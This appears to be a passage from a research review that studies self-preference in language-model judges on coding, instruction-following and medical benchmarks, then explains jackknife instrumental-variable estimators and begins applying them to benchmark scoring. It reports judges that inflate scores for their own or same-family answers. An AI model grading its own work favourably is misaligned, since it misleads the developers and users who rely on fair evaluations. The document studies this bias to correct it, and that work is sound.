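Strong models may also make subtler mistakes, which any judge would find harder to catch. To check this, Pombal's team compared GPT-5 with one model of similar ability at a time, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to wrongly pass its own program as Claude Sonnet's (interval 3.1 to 12.8). The ratio was 7 against GPT-oss-120B and 12 against Qwen 3 235B. Subtler mistakes therefore explain part of the ratio of 20, but probably not all of it.

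The rest plausibly arises because a model that missed a bug while writing a program misses it again while judging. Models from the same family might then miss the same bugs, and GPT-5 passed GPT-oss-120B's failures 12 times as often as those of models from other families. More reasoning does not seem to help with this. When the team turned up Claude Sonnet's reasoning on IFEval, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but so did its ratio, from 0.98 to about 1.6.

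Rubrics do have an advantage over the common alternative of asking a judge which of two answers is better. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found much less self-preference with rubrics than with these side-by-side comparisons. Single overall scores produced about as much self-preference as rubrics.

### The ten points on HealthBench

HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria written by people. Pombal's team used the majority verdict of five judges, one from each model family, as the reference. They subtracted the reference score from each judge's score for a candidate, then subtracted that judge's average difference across all candidates to remove general leniency.

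By this measure, Gemma 3 4B raised its own score by 10.9 points out of 100 and GPT-5 raised its own by 4.6. No other judge raised its own score by more than 2.6, and five of the twelve lowered theirs. The paper's headline figure of "up to 10 points" therefore comes from Gemma 3 4B, a small judge that agreed with the reference on only 71% of the criteria.

Some of those 10.9 points may come from poor judging. A judge that can hardly tell good answers from bad ones pulls every score towards the middle, and Gemma 3 4B, a weak candidate itself, marked GPT-5 down by 12.5 points. But poor judging cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemma 3 4B raised the two larger Gemma models by 8.5 and 5.8 points but the two Llama models, which were even weaker candidates than it was, by only 0.5 and 1.6.

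GPT-5's 4.6 points are more troubling because developers are more likely to use GPT-5 as a judge. Those points would not have changed first place here, since GPT-5 led the next model by 8 points on the reference, but they could easily decide a closer contest. The reference also includes a vote from GPT-5's family, and the ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 when the team left that vote out.

The twelve judges showed no overall self-preference on HealthBench, because some favoured themselves and others did the opposite. Judges were more likely to favour themselves on criteria about communication, emergency referrals and global health, although the estimate for communication is very imprecise. The paper also warns about criteria with negative weights, but these raised the odds of a self-favouring error by only 8%.

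### What a committee of five families fixed

On the two checkable benchmarks, the team also tried a committee made up of the largest judge from each family, which decided by majority vote. On LiveCodeBench, this cut GPT-5's ratio from 20.2 to 4.2 and Claude Sonnet's from 1.8 to 1.3. On IFEval, none of the changes was statistically clear.

Even with voting, the committee missed GPT-5's failures about four times as often as those of other families. GPT-5 had only one vote in five, so at least two other judges must have missed each of these failures. The judges do share some errors, since they agreed more often than chance would predict on tests that every candidate had failed, where any "pass" is wrong. The ratios for Gemma and Maverick were 0.4 and 0.5, so the committee caught their failures more reliably than those of other families. Voting removed much of the self-preference but still favoured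 models whose mistakes are hard to detect.

The paper attributes most of the improvement to accurate judges. But the regression behind this claim predicts the average of the members' individual ratios, not the committee's ratio, so it cannot show what makes a committee work.

### The same answer before eight judges

A program can rarely check the answer to a medical question. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) got around this by comparing how different judges scored the same answers. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had asked. Each model then judged all eight answers to each question, with the names hidden and the order shuffled. It scored them from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and ranked them from best to worst.

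answer rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model's own judge

A bias of +2 means that a model's own judge ranks its answer two positions higher than the other judges do. The two rank columns below are derived from the paper's win rates and average ranks. The bias also includes a small correction for the order of presentation.

| Model | Rank from its own judge | Rank from the others | Answer rank bias |
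|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 (2.84–3.04) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | +2.22 (2.12–2.33) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 (1.16–1.32) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 (0.92–1.02) |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 (0.61–0.85) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 (0.58–0.79) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 (0.53–0.76) |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 (0.23–0.42) |

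All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. About an eighth of this gap arises because the other judges move their own answers up, which pushes the rest down. Opus's bias is modest partly because the other judges already ranked its answers second on average, which left almost no room for a larger bias.

The rubric scores are harder to interpret because a strict judge can give its own answers low scores and still rank them above all others. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them more than two positions higher. Raw scores from different judges therefore cannot show which judges are biased.

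Hiding names, the obvious precaution, did not reduce the bias here. On a sample of 200 questions, revealing the names lowered the average bias slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15. Removing the five criteria did not help either. The bias was 1.26 on the 100 questions that the judges ranked without them.

Ansari and colleagues infer that rubric design is not an effective way to control self-preference. That conclusion seems too strong. One of their criteria was "How useful is the response for providing high-quality clinical care?", which leaves nearly everything to the judge, and the instructions allowed the ranking to depart from the scores. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about rubrics with precise criteria.

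In a second experiment, with 200 simulated consultations, the average bias was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions. Physicians have not finished rating the answers, so nobody knows yet whether the judges or their rivals were more accurate.

### Grading against an official answer

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found no self-preference at all. Lin took 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations and had GPT-5.6 Sol extract the official answers and marking criteria, where these existed. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, then answered the questions and graded everyone's answers three times. The average scores, as a share of full marks, were:

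| Judge | Luna's answers | Sonnet's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.874 | 0.886 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.861 | 0.864 |

Both judges graded Sonnet's answers slightly higher, and Luna did so by a wider margin than Sonnet. Both also gave an empty answer sheet zero every time and the official answers 99% on average.

To find out what made the grading reliable, Lin removed parts of the guidance on 12 of the questions. The judges agreed as well as before without the detailed criteria, as long as they had the official answer. When the official answer was removed, agreement fell from 0.888 to 0.628, on a scale where 1 means the judges are interchangeable, and scores rose by 7 percentage points.

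The results may differ because a judge with an official answer mainly has to compare two texts, while a judge on LiveCodeBench has to work out for itself whether a program would pass a test. The LiveCodeBench criterion is just as objective, but the judge can repeat the mistake it made when writing the program. If so, an independent reference answer should protect against self-preference better than precise criteria do. Measuring self-preference in Lin's stripped-down conditions would test that.

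Lin's study is small, with one model per family, and the scores were so high that judges had few chances to overlook a failure. Its evidence that official answers reduce the problem is stronger than its evidence that they eliminate it.

### Weak judging that looks like self-preference

A judge is likely to make mistakes when grading answers to questions that it gets wrong itself. If it guesses between its own wrong answer and a better one, it will choose its own half the time, and a careless analyst will count every such vote as self-preference.

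Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, devised a control for measuring a judge model's self-preference. For each question on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference model's, they replaced the judge's answer with another model's equally unsuccessful one and asked the judge to compare it with the reference. The judge's support for its own answer counts as self-preference only to the extent that it exceeds its support for the replacement.

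On MMLU, for example, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of winning and other models' wrong answers 43%, a self-preference of 19 percentage points. For the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B, the chances were 54% and 51%, so nearly all of its apparent self-preference was poor judging. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the experiments lost statistical significance.

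The 10.4% is easy to misread because the starting figure includes every vote for the judge's own inferior answer, so it would be zero only if the judge never made that mistake. Most of the models were also old and fairly small, and they chose between pairs of answers without a rubric. Pombal's ratio already compares a judge's errors on its own answers with its errors on others' answers, and the comparison on tests that both models failed makes much the same correction as the control by Roytburg and colleagues.

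The objection matters more for the weakest judges in the medical study. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would place its own at 4.5 on average. The other judges ranked Qwen 3.8 27B's answers at 7.0, so random ranking by Qwen would look like a bias of +2.5. Its actual bias of +0.32 could therefore come entirely from noise in its rankings. Noise doesn't explain the results for GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, because the other judges ranked their answers above the middle and noise would have moved those answers down.

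The designs differ in what they can rule out:

| Comparison | What it rules out | What can still look like self-preference |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, its own answers and those of others | A judge that is lenient with everyone | Better answers or less obvious mistakes |
| One judge, two failed answers to the same question | Better answers and confusion about hard questions | Less obvious mistakes in the judge's own answer |
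| One answer, its own judge and outside judges | Differences between answers | Noise, if the answer is poor, or a judge that is right when the others are wrong |

Combining the last two would be more convincing. Researchers would take two answers that fail the same criterion, one of them from the model itself, and have the model's own judge and outside judges grade both. If the outside judges catch both failures equally often but the model's own judge tends to miss the model's failure, neither difficulty nor general leniency can explain the difference. This requires known verdicts and grades from every judge for every candidate.

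Even this would not show whether the judge recognises its own work or merely shares the writer's blind spots. The score is equally wrong either way, but the remedy may differ, because removing signs of authorship can help only if the judge recognises its work. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied recognition separately by removing writing style. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a common list of 200, and all ten judged the sets on a seven-point scale. Seven judges gave their own sets higher scores on average, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges. They also excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same marks.

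The researchers then attached labels, some of them false. The same set scored 0.43 points higher when labelled "your own selection" than when labelled as the work of "another language model", regardless of who had chosen it. This seems to conflict with the medical study, where revealing model names made little difference. Perhaps a model reacts more strongly to "your own" than to a product name, which it may not connect with itself. The result from Chae and colleagues is a good reason for developers to keep such labels out of the judge's instructions, but hiding authorship will not remove a preference that comes from the content.

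### Evidence on who wrote the rubric

All of these experiments measure grading. Their criteria came from people, programs or examination boards, or were the same for every judge, so the experiments cannot show how much a candidate model gains from writing the rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that researchers usually treat a rubric as instructions for the judge and seldom as a possible source of bias.

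*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes two findings that come close to showing that a model's rubrics favor its own answers. It reports that judges in *RubricBench* were about 27% more accurate with expert criteria than with model-written ones, but the model-written rubrics might be equally bad for every candidate. It also reports that scores in ProfBench, another benchmark with rubrics, were inflated when the same model wrote and applied the rubric. This does not show whether that model's own answers gained more than its rivals' answers.

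*DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test. It uses reports that 59 systems wrote from news articles in four languages for a 2025 competition. The criteria were short questions with acceptable answers, such as the height of the Statue of Liberty, which could be given in feet or metres. A report's score was the share of these questions that it answered. The same automatic judge scored the same reports with criteria written by people, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by Llama.

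The ranking of systems under Claude's criteria correlated at 0.90 with the ranking under human criteria, compared with only 0.47 for Llama's. Ten of the systems used Crucible, a Llama-based program that drafts its own questions and answers and then builds a report around them. These ten stood out with inflated scores under Llama's criteria, but not under Claude's.

The most likely explanation is a shared model, probably together with the question-and-answer format that Crucible and the test both rely on. The format alone is not enough, because Claude's criteria took the same form. Llama's criteria may also have been worse in general, which could explain the low correlation but not why these ten systems gained so much more than the others.

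The evidence is limited. The researchers did not assign models to the systems, and they did not run Crucible with Claude, although they expect Claude's criteria would then favour it in the same way. Crucible also drafts something like a rubric before it writes, so an ordinary model that just answers the question would probably gain less. The "Claude" criteria were not purely Claude's, because Llama merged duplicate questions, chose the final wording and removed implausible answers. The ten systems gained no obvious advantage from Llama's edits, so who proposes the criteria may matter more than who edits them.

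A cleaner experiment would not be difficult. Three models from different families could each answer the same prompts and write a rubric for those prompts, and a judge from a fourth family could apply all three rubrics to all the answers. With a human-written rubric for comparison, researchers could calculate self-bias as Yuan's team did for test questions. Repeating the experiment with fixed criteria, which the models would only weight, would show how much of the self-bias comes from choosing the criteria and how much from weighting them.

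## How leave-one-out estimators remove an observation's influence on its own measure

A model that helps write its own test builds its mistakes into that test. Economists have dealt with a similar problem since at least the 1970s, in studies where each observation helps to compute a variable that is supposed to be independent of it. They usually recompute the variable for each observation, leaving that observation out.

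### Drawing a lenient examiner

Suppose an economist wants to know whether a patent makes a startup more inventive. Startups whose first application succeeds go on to file more applications than those whose first application fails. But a firm with better scientists is more likely to win the first patent, and would have filed more applications even without that patent. Ordinary least squares (OLS) regression, which here just compares the two groups' averages, would therefore overstate the patent's effect.

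The US patent office assigns applications to examiners almost at random. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2026) describes how each application goes to an art unit, a group of examiners who specialise in one technology. Many units then assign it by the last digit of its serial number, or give it to the first examiner who is free. Some examiners are more lenient, meaning that they grant a larger share of their applications. A firm that draws a lenient examiner is therefore more likely to get a patent, for a reason unrelated to its scientists' work.

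The examiner can therefore serve as an instrument, a variable that affects who gets the treatment (here, the patent) but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome (later applications). Economists call this a leniency design and have also used it with judges, doctors and loan officers.

Suppose a coin flip determines which of two examiners reviews each firm's patent application. The lenient examiner grants 60% of applications and the strict one grants 40%. Firms assigned to the lenient examiner later file 2.1 applications on average, and those assigned to the strict examiner file 2.0. Apart from luck, the two groups differ only in how many firms received patents. So 20 extra patents per 100 firms led to 10 extra later applications, or half an application per patent.

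Real studies have hundreds of examiners, and economists combine them with two-stage least squares (2SLS). Let x be 1 if firm i gets the patent and 0 if it does not, and let y be the number of applications it files later. Leaving out constants, the model is

x(i) = ℓ(i) + v(i)

y(i) = β × x(i) + e(i)

In the first equation, which is the first stage, ℓ(i) is the leniency of the examiner who handled the application, and v(i) is everything else that affected the decision. In the second equation, β is the effect of a patent, and e(i) is everything else that affects later applications. Good scientists raise both v and e, so the two errors have a positive covariance, σ, which biases OLS.

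2SLS first estimates each examiner's leniency, in the simplest case as the share of applications the examiner granted. It then regresses y on this estimate instead of on x. Each examiner has a separate instrument, a variable that is 1 for that examiner's cases and 0 for all others.

### How a case gets into its own instrument

An examiner's grant rate includes the decision on firm i's own application. If the examiner handled n cases, the measured leniency is the true leniency plus the average of all n first-stage errors:

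measured ℓ(i) = ℓ(i) + [v(1) + v(2) + … + v(n)] / n

One of these errors is v(i), which has covariance σ with e(i). If the cases are independent, the other n − 1 errors are unrelated to e(i) and drop out on average. The error in the measured leniency therefore has a covariance of σ/n with e(i). With N applications and K examiners who handle equal numbers of cases, n is N/K, so

average of [measured ℓ(i) − ℓ(i)] × e(i) = (K/N) × σ

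Mikusheva and Sun (2023), in *Weak Identification with Many Instruments*, derive the same term for any number K of instruments, provided the errors have the same variances and covariance for every observation. The instrument, which was supposed to be unrelated to the firm's scientists, is now slightly related to them.

In the extreme case, K equals N and every examiner handles a single application. An examiner's measured leniency is then 100% if they grant it and 0% if they refuse it. This makes measured leniency identical to the decision, so 2SLS gives the same estimate as OLS.

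Between these extremes, 2SLS retains part of the OLS bias. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues give a rule of thumb:

2SLS bias ≈ OLS bias ÷ [(1 − R²) × E(F)]

R² is the share of the variation in decisions that differences between examiners explain, and it is usually close to zero. F compares the differences between examiners' grant rates with the differences that chance alone would produce. Its expected value, E(F), is 1 if all examiners are equally lenient. Economists often want F to exceed 10, which keeps the bias below roughly a tenth of the OLS bias.

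Suppose half of the examiners would grant 40% of all applications and the other half 60%. The rule then gives:

| Cases per examiner | Variation in measured leniency due to luck | Expected F | Share of OLS bias that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.2 | 86% |
| 50 | 32% | 3.1 | 34% |
| 500 | 5% | 21.8 | 5% |

When each examiner has only five cases, those who look lenient mostly just happened to receive strong applications, so comparing examiners is not much better than comparing firms. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help, because doubling both applications and examiners leaves the ratio of examiners to applications, K/N, unchanged.

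Researchers can also create this problem from a single good instrument. Mikusheva and Sun cite a 1991 study by Angrist and Krueger that estimated the effect of schooling on wages. The study used people's quarter of birth as its instrument, which affects how long they must legally stay in school. Combining quarter with year of birth gave 30 instruments, and combining it with both year and state of birth gave 1,530.

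### Measuring leniency from other cases

Using different cases in each stage avoids the bias that arises when the same case appears in both. According to Mikusheva and Sun, Angrist and Krueger proposed in 1995 to split the sample in half, estimate leniency from one half, and use that estimate as the instrument for the other half. This works because the decisions in the first half are independent of the firms in the second. But the leniency estimates are noisier because they rest on half as many cases.

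The jackknife, a general statistical technique that recomputes an estimate with one observation left out, wastes less data. For each application, it measures the examiner's leniency from all of that examiner's other cases. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues trace the idea to a 1977 paper by Phillips and Hale. In *Jackknife Instrumental Variables Estimation* (1995, journal version 1999), Angrist, Imbens and Krueger describe the resulting instrument as independent of the errors even in finite samples. Economists call the estimator JIVE.

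Take an examiner who granted three of five applications:

| Application | Leniency with its own case | Leniency without it |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three granted | 3/5 = 0.60 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Each of the two refused | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Suppose one of the three granted applications succeeded only because the firm has excellent scientists. With worse scientists, the ordinary grant rate would have been 0.40 instead of 0.60, so the scientists have raised the firm's own instrument by 0.20. The leave-out figure for this application is 0.50 either way, because it depends only on the other four decisions.

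Among the cases of a single examiner, granted applications always get a lower leave-out figure than refused ones, as the table shows. This does not introduce a new bias in the opposite direction, because the estimator is biased only if the figure depends on the application's own errors, and the leave-out figure does not.

A formula makes it unnecessary to run a separate first stage for each case. Let P(i,j) be the weight that the decision in case i has in the measured leniency for case j. For examiners, Ligtenberg and Woutersen (2024), in *Multidimensional clustering in judge designs*, show that this weight is 1/n if the same examiner handled both cases and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call the table of these weights the projection matrix, and its diagonal contains the weights P(i,i) that cases have in their own measures. The 2SLS estimate is

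β(2SLS) = Σ P(i,j) x(i) y(j) ÷ Σ P(i,j) x(i) x(j)

where both sums run over all pairs of cases, including each case paired with itself. JIVE deletes the diagonal:

β(JIVE) = Σ P(i,j) x(i) y(j) ÷ Σ P(i,j) x(i) x(j), for i ≠ j only

An older version of the estimator also adjusts the remaining weights slightly and gives almost the same answer. The deleted terms pair each firm's patent with that firm's own later applications, as OLS does. The K in K/N comes from the diagonal, where an examiner with n cases contributes n weights of 1/n. These add up to 1 for each examiner, so the diagonal adds up to K, the number of examiners.

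Using a better prediction method for the first stage may not remove the bias if the case stays in. Mikusheva and Sun report simulations by Angrist and Frandsen, based on two real studies, that used two machine-learning methods, LASSO and random forests, for the first stage. In almost all cases, the bias was about as large as with OLS or 2SLS. A method that selects the most useful instruments can still overfit if many instruments each matter a little.

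### Group averages bring the case back

Patent examiners are interchangeable only within an art unit. A software examiner may grant fewer patents than a chemistry examiner because the applications differ, so economists compare examiners with colleagues in the same unit and year. They do this with control variables that in effect subtract the average for that unit and year from each case.

In JIVE, this subtraction partly restores an observation's influence on its own measure. Suppose the examiner who granted three of five applications has one colleague in the art unit, who granted one of five. The application with the excellent scientists has a leave-out figure of 0.50, from which JIVE subtracts the average leave-out figure for all ten cases in the unit. The application is left out of its own figure but included in the figures for its examiner's other four cases. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues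 show that, as a result, this average always equals the unit's ordinary grant rate.

| | Examiner grants the application | Examiner refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-out figure | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average that JIVE subtracts | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Relative leniency in JIVE | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Relative leniency in UJIVE | 0.15 | 0.15 |

A firm with better scientists now has a lower instrument, so the bias usually runs in the opposite direction to that of 2SLS.

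Kolesár's unbiased jackknife estimator (UJIVE), which dates from 2013, leaves the case out of the whole comparison. In the example, it subtracts the average of 0.50, the examiner's rate without the application, and 0.20, the colleague's rate. The result is 0.15 regardless of the decision. In general, the relative leniency for case i is

UJIVE leniency(i) = Σ z(i,k) × π(k, without i), summed over examiners k

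where z(i,k) is the indicator for examiner k minus its average in the group, and π(k, without i) is that examiner's leniency compared with a reference colleague, estimated without case i.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues derive the bias of all these estimators from one quantity, the total weight W that cases have in their own measures. If the errors vary equally in all cases,

bias ≈ W ÷ [K × (E(F) − 1) + W] × σ/var(v)

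The last column below gives the bias, in units of σ/var(v), for a study with 50,000 applications, 1,000 examiners, L = 500 control variables and an expected F of 3:

| Estimator | Total own weight W | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| OLS | N − L | 0.96 |
| 2SLS | K | 0.33 |
| JIVE | −L | −0.33 |
| UJIVE | 0 | 0 |

JIVE is as biased as the method it was meant to improve when there are half as many controls as examiners, but it differs negligibly from UJIVE when there are only a few controls. Many researchers compute a leave-out grant rate by hand and use it in an ordinary instrumental-variables regression. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues advise against this because small choices in how the measure handles controls can greatly change the bias.

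### Related cases bring the bias back

Leaving out one case is enough only if the other cases are independent of it. Suppose two of an examiner's five applications come from the same firm. Leaving out the first when calculating its leniency figure gives the second a weight of 1/4. If the same scientists wrote both, the figure still reflects their skill, and with more weight than the 1/5 the first application would have had if it were included.

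Statisticians call a group of related cases a cluster. Ligtenberg and Woutersen write the total bias term in 2SLS as two sums:

Σ E[v(i) e(i)] / n(i) + Σ E[v(i) e(j)] / n(i)

Here n(i) is the number of cases that the examiner of case i handled. JIVE removes the first sum, which runs over all cases, but leaves the second, which runs over pairs of different cases in the same cluster with the same examiner. Leaving out the whole cluster removes the second sum too. In the example, this means measuring leniency from the three other applications. Frandsen, Leslie and McIntyre provide software for this in *CJIVE*.

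Kolesár, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Inference for Quadratic Forms*, extend UJIVE in the same way and test it on simulated data. They generated 1,000 datasets of 600 observations in 150 clusters, and tested a hypothesis that they knew to be true. A sound test at the 5% level should reject it in 5% of the datasets. The actual rates of false rejection were:

| Method | 50 instruments and 50 controls | 100 and 100 | 150 and 150 |
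|---|---|---|---|
| 2SLS | 53.7% | 92.3% | 99.7% |
| Cluster JIVE | 7.9% | 22.3% | 53.4% |
| Kolesár and colleagues' method | 6.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Cluster JIVE does reasonably well with few instruments and controls but fails as the simulation adds more, probably because its designers did not allow for many controls. The controls can restore a cluster's influence on its own measure, just as art-unit averages can for a single case. Standard errors that are too small may also cause some of the false rejections. The simulation adds instruments and controls together, so it does not show how much each contributes.

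Researchers dispute how often this matters in practice. Ligtenberg and Woutersen examined 65 papers with leniency designs and found that 58 used some form of leave-out. In 51 of those 58, the standard errors in the main results or robustness checks allowed for relationships between cases that the leave-out ignored. If those relationships are real, the estimates may still be biased.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues argue that the decision to cluster standard errors should depend on how cases reach examiners. If an office assigns every application separately, correlated errors alone are no reason to cluster. The bias formula partly supports this view, because related cases count only if they also share an examiner. Under separate random assignment, they share one only by chance. If an office assigns a day's applications to one examiner together, they always share one, and the researcher needs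 to leave out the whole day. By this reasoning, many of the 51 papers may have had less bias than their standard errors imply.

When Ligtenberg and Woutersen allowed for further clusters in two older studies, the estimates moved in opposite directions. The estimated effect on reoffending became slightly more negative in a study of electronic monitoring of offenders and less negative in a study of decisions not to prosecute. The original bias is therefore hard to guess without recalculating.

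If a cluster contains all of one examiner's cases, it can't be left out, because no cases would remain from which to measure the examiner's leniency. This would happen, for example, if an examiner's applicants all benefited from the same helpful advice. Thirty of the 65 papers treat each decision-maker's cases as related in their main results. Wiemann (2024), in *Optimal Categorical Instrumental Variables*, notes that no jackknife estimator works if cases are arbitrarily correlated within an examiner. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues would reply that independent assignment never justifies treating the examiner as a cluster. That answers the question about standard errors, but it doesn't help if the examiner affects the firm in ways other than through the patent.

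### A reanalysis of 32,514 patent applications

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues applied UJIVE to data from a 2020 study of startups by Farre-Mensa, Hegde and Ljungqvist. The sample contains 32,514 first-time applications, of which the office approved 65%. The estimates are the effects of approval on the probability of each later event, with standard errors in brackets:

| Later event | UJIVE | 2SLS | OLS |
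|---|---|---|---|
| Firm files another application | 0.173 (0.055) | 0.232 (0.016) | 0.234 (0.006) |
| Office approves another application | 0.259 (0.050) | 0.240 (0.014) | 0.223 (0.005) |
| Another patent cites a later one | 0.183 (0.049) | 0.173 (0.014) | 0.164 (0.005) |

The UJIVE estimate is that a first patent raises the chance of another application by 17 percentage points. 2SLS gives 23 points, almost the same as OLS, so the instruments seem to have barely changed the estimate. For the other two events in the table, 2SLS lies about halfway between OLS and UJIVE. The paper says that 2SLS generally falls between the two, as the theory predicts, and this is true for five of its six outcomes. The exception is the number of later applications on a logarithmic scale, for which 2SLS gives 0.374, OLS 0.357 and UJIVE 0.323.

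The reanalysis confirms the original conclusion that patents encourage further innovation, but it is weaker evidence that 2SLS was wrong in these data. UJIVE and OLS differ by 0.061 on later applications, only slightly more than the standard error of UJIVE, and by less than one standard error on the other two events. The case against 2SLS rests mainly on the theory and on the 2SLS standard errors, which are three to four times smaller than those of UJIVE. Including each case in its own measure makes the instrument look stronger than it is, so the 2SLS estimate also looks more precise than it is.

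The original study measured leniency by hand, from examiners' earlier approval rates, and found a still larger effect of 0.265 on later applications. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the many controls biased this measure, much as they bias JIVE. But that bias should usually run in the opposite direction to OLS bias, and for later applications both the OLS estimate and the original study's estimate are higher than the UJIVE estimate. Their explanation fits the results for citations better.

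### What leaving out costs

The jackknife's main drawback is its larger standard errors. Davidson and MacKinnon compared JIVE with older estimators in extensive simulations and found "no evidence to suggest that JIVE should ever be used". Its estimates were always more spread out than those of 2SLS, often much more, and it did particularly badly when the instruments were weak. Wiemann reports similar instability in both JIVE and UJIVE.

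The patent results show why this objection is serious. Suppose the UJIVE estimates are exactly right. For later applications, 2SLS would then have a bias of 0.059 and a standard error of 0.016, for a typical error of 0.061, compared with 0.055 for UJIVE. For later approvals, the typical error would be 0.024 for 2SLS and 0.050 for UJIVE, so 2SLS would be better for someone who only wants an estimate close to the truth. But the 95% interval from 2SLS for later applications, 0.20 to 0.26, would miss the true value of 0.173. UJIVE is therefore the better choice for a researcher who needs a reliable margin of error, and less clearly better for one who only needs a good guess.

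The same trade-off appears in other uses of the jackknife. In *When is it worthwhile to jackknife?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2024) study a version that estimates the bias and subtracts it. With few unknown quantities and a large sample, the added variance can outweigh the bias removed. They prove that the correction can bring large gains when the number of unknown quantities grows with the sample, as it does in a study with many examiners.

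JIVE is also unreliable when instruments are weak. An instrumental-variables estimate is a ratio whose denominator measures how strongly the examiners affect the decisions. If all examiners are equally lenient, JIVE's numerator and denominator are both noise around zero, and the estimate can take almost any value. In the same situation, 2SLS gives roughly the OLS answer with a small standard error, which is arguably more dangerous because the problem is harder to notice.

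JIVE can nevertheless work with much weaker instruments than 2SLS can. Mikusheva and Sun give the conditions under which each estimator approaches the true value as the data grow. In terms of F, 2SLS requires a large E(F) − 1, whereas JIVE requires only a large √K × (E(F) − 1). In the earlier example with five cases per examiner, E(F) was 1.21, far below the usual threshold of 10. With 25 examiners, the quantity that matters for JIVE is about 1, and the estimate would be nearly worthless. With 10,000 examiners it is about 21, and JIVE would work well even though 2SLS would still have 86% of the OLS bias.

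Wiemann proposes a different compromise, which is to sort examiners into a few types, such as strict and lenient, and estimate one leniency for each type. Because each type contains many cases, a single case has little influence on its own measure. In his simulations and in an application to bail judges, the method was nearly as stable as 2SLS and much less biased. Its full theoretical advantages depend on examiners really falling into a few types, which is a strong assumption.

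### An instrument that was never valid

Leaving a case out removes only that case's influence on its own measure and cannot make an invalid instrument valid. *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Słoczyński, Sun and Uysal, 2026) lists the assumptions an instrument must satisfy. The instrument must be as good as random (independence), affect the outcome only through the treatment (exclusion), and change the treatment for at least some people (relevance). If the treatment affects people differently, the instrument must also shift the treatment in the same direction for everyone it influences (monotonicity).

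Exclusion could easily fail for patents. In the example with two examiners, the lenient examiner's firms filed 0.1 more applications each, which implied an effect of half an application per patent. Suppose patents have no effect, but the lenient examiner also decides a year sooner, and the earlier decision leads firms to file those 0.1 extra applications. The calculation would still give one half, as would JIVE or UJIVE. Dividing by the 20-point difference in grant rates makes a small direct effect of the examiner look five times as large. Farre-Mensa and his co-authors addressed this possibility by estimating the effects of review speed and the patent together.

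Monotonicity requires that an examiner who is more lenient overall would grant every application a stricter colleague would. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues think this is unlikely to hold exactly, since examiners weigh novelty and usefulness differently and some make more mistakes. They show that a weaker condition is enough: for each firm, the examiners who would grant its application must be more lenient on average than those who would refuse it. Research on panels of judges, whose members all decide the same case, found that judges often violate monotonicity, but not by enough to bias the estimates much.

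Independence can be partly tested. If assignment is random, lenient examiners should not receive better applications, so the patent's estimated "effect" on anything that happened earlier should be zero. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues ran this check on eight characteristics, and only one estimate differed significantly from zero at the 5% level, about what chance would produce. The estimate for earlier rounds of venture capital funding was close to zero (−0.024, with a standard error of 0.035).

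They also describe the estimates as negligible, but this is not true for the most direct measures of quality, the decisions of foreign patent offices on the same inventions. Only 3,287 of the applications have a European decision, and the 95% interval for the European estimate runs from about −0.40 to 0.43. For Japanese decisions, the estimate is 0.525 with a standard error of 1.258. We cannot tell from these data whether lenient examiners received better inventions, so the case for random assignment depends mainly on what is known about how art units distribute their work.

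## Scoring each model only on what other models wrote or graded

A jackknife estimate of an examiner's leniency leaves out the outcome of the application being studied. Benchmark organisers can do something similar by scoring each model without the questions it wrote or the grades it gave itself.

### A table of judges and candidates

Suppose four model families, A to D, each supply one judge and one candidate, and every judge rates every candidate from 0 to 100. With judges as rows and candidates as columns, the (invented) ratings are:

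| Judge | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C | Candidate D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **82** | 72 | 71 | 68 |
| B | 76 | **78** | 77 | 74 |
| C | 70 | 72 | **71** | 68 |
| D | 64 | 66 | 65 | **62** |

The bold ratings on the diagonal are endogenous because they come from the candidate's own family. For model-written tests, the rows are authors, and each cell holds a candidate's score on one author's test. If one model writes the test and another grades it, each cell has an author, a judge and a candidate, and it is endogenous if the author or the judge comes from the candidate's family.

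Let S(j,c) be the score in row j and column c. Then

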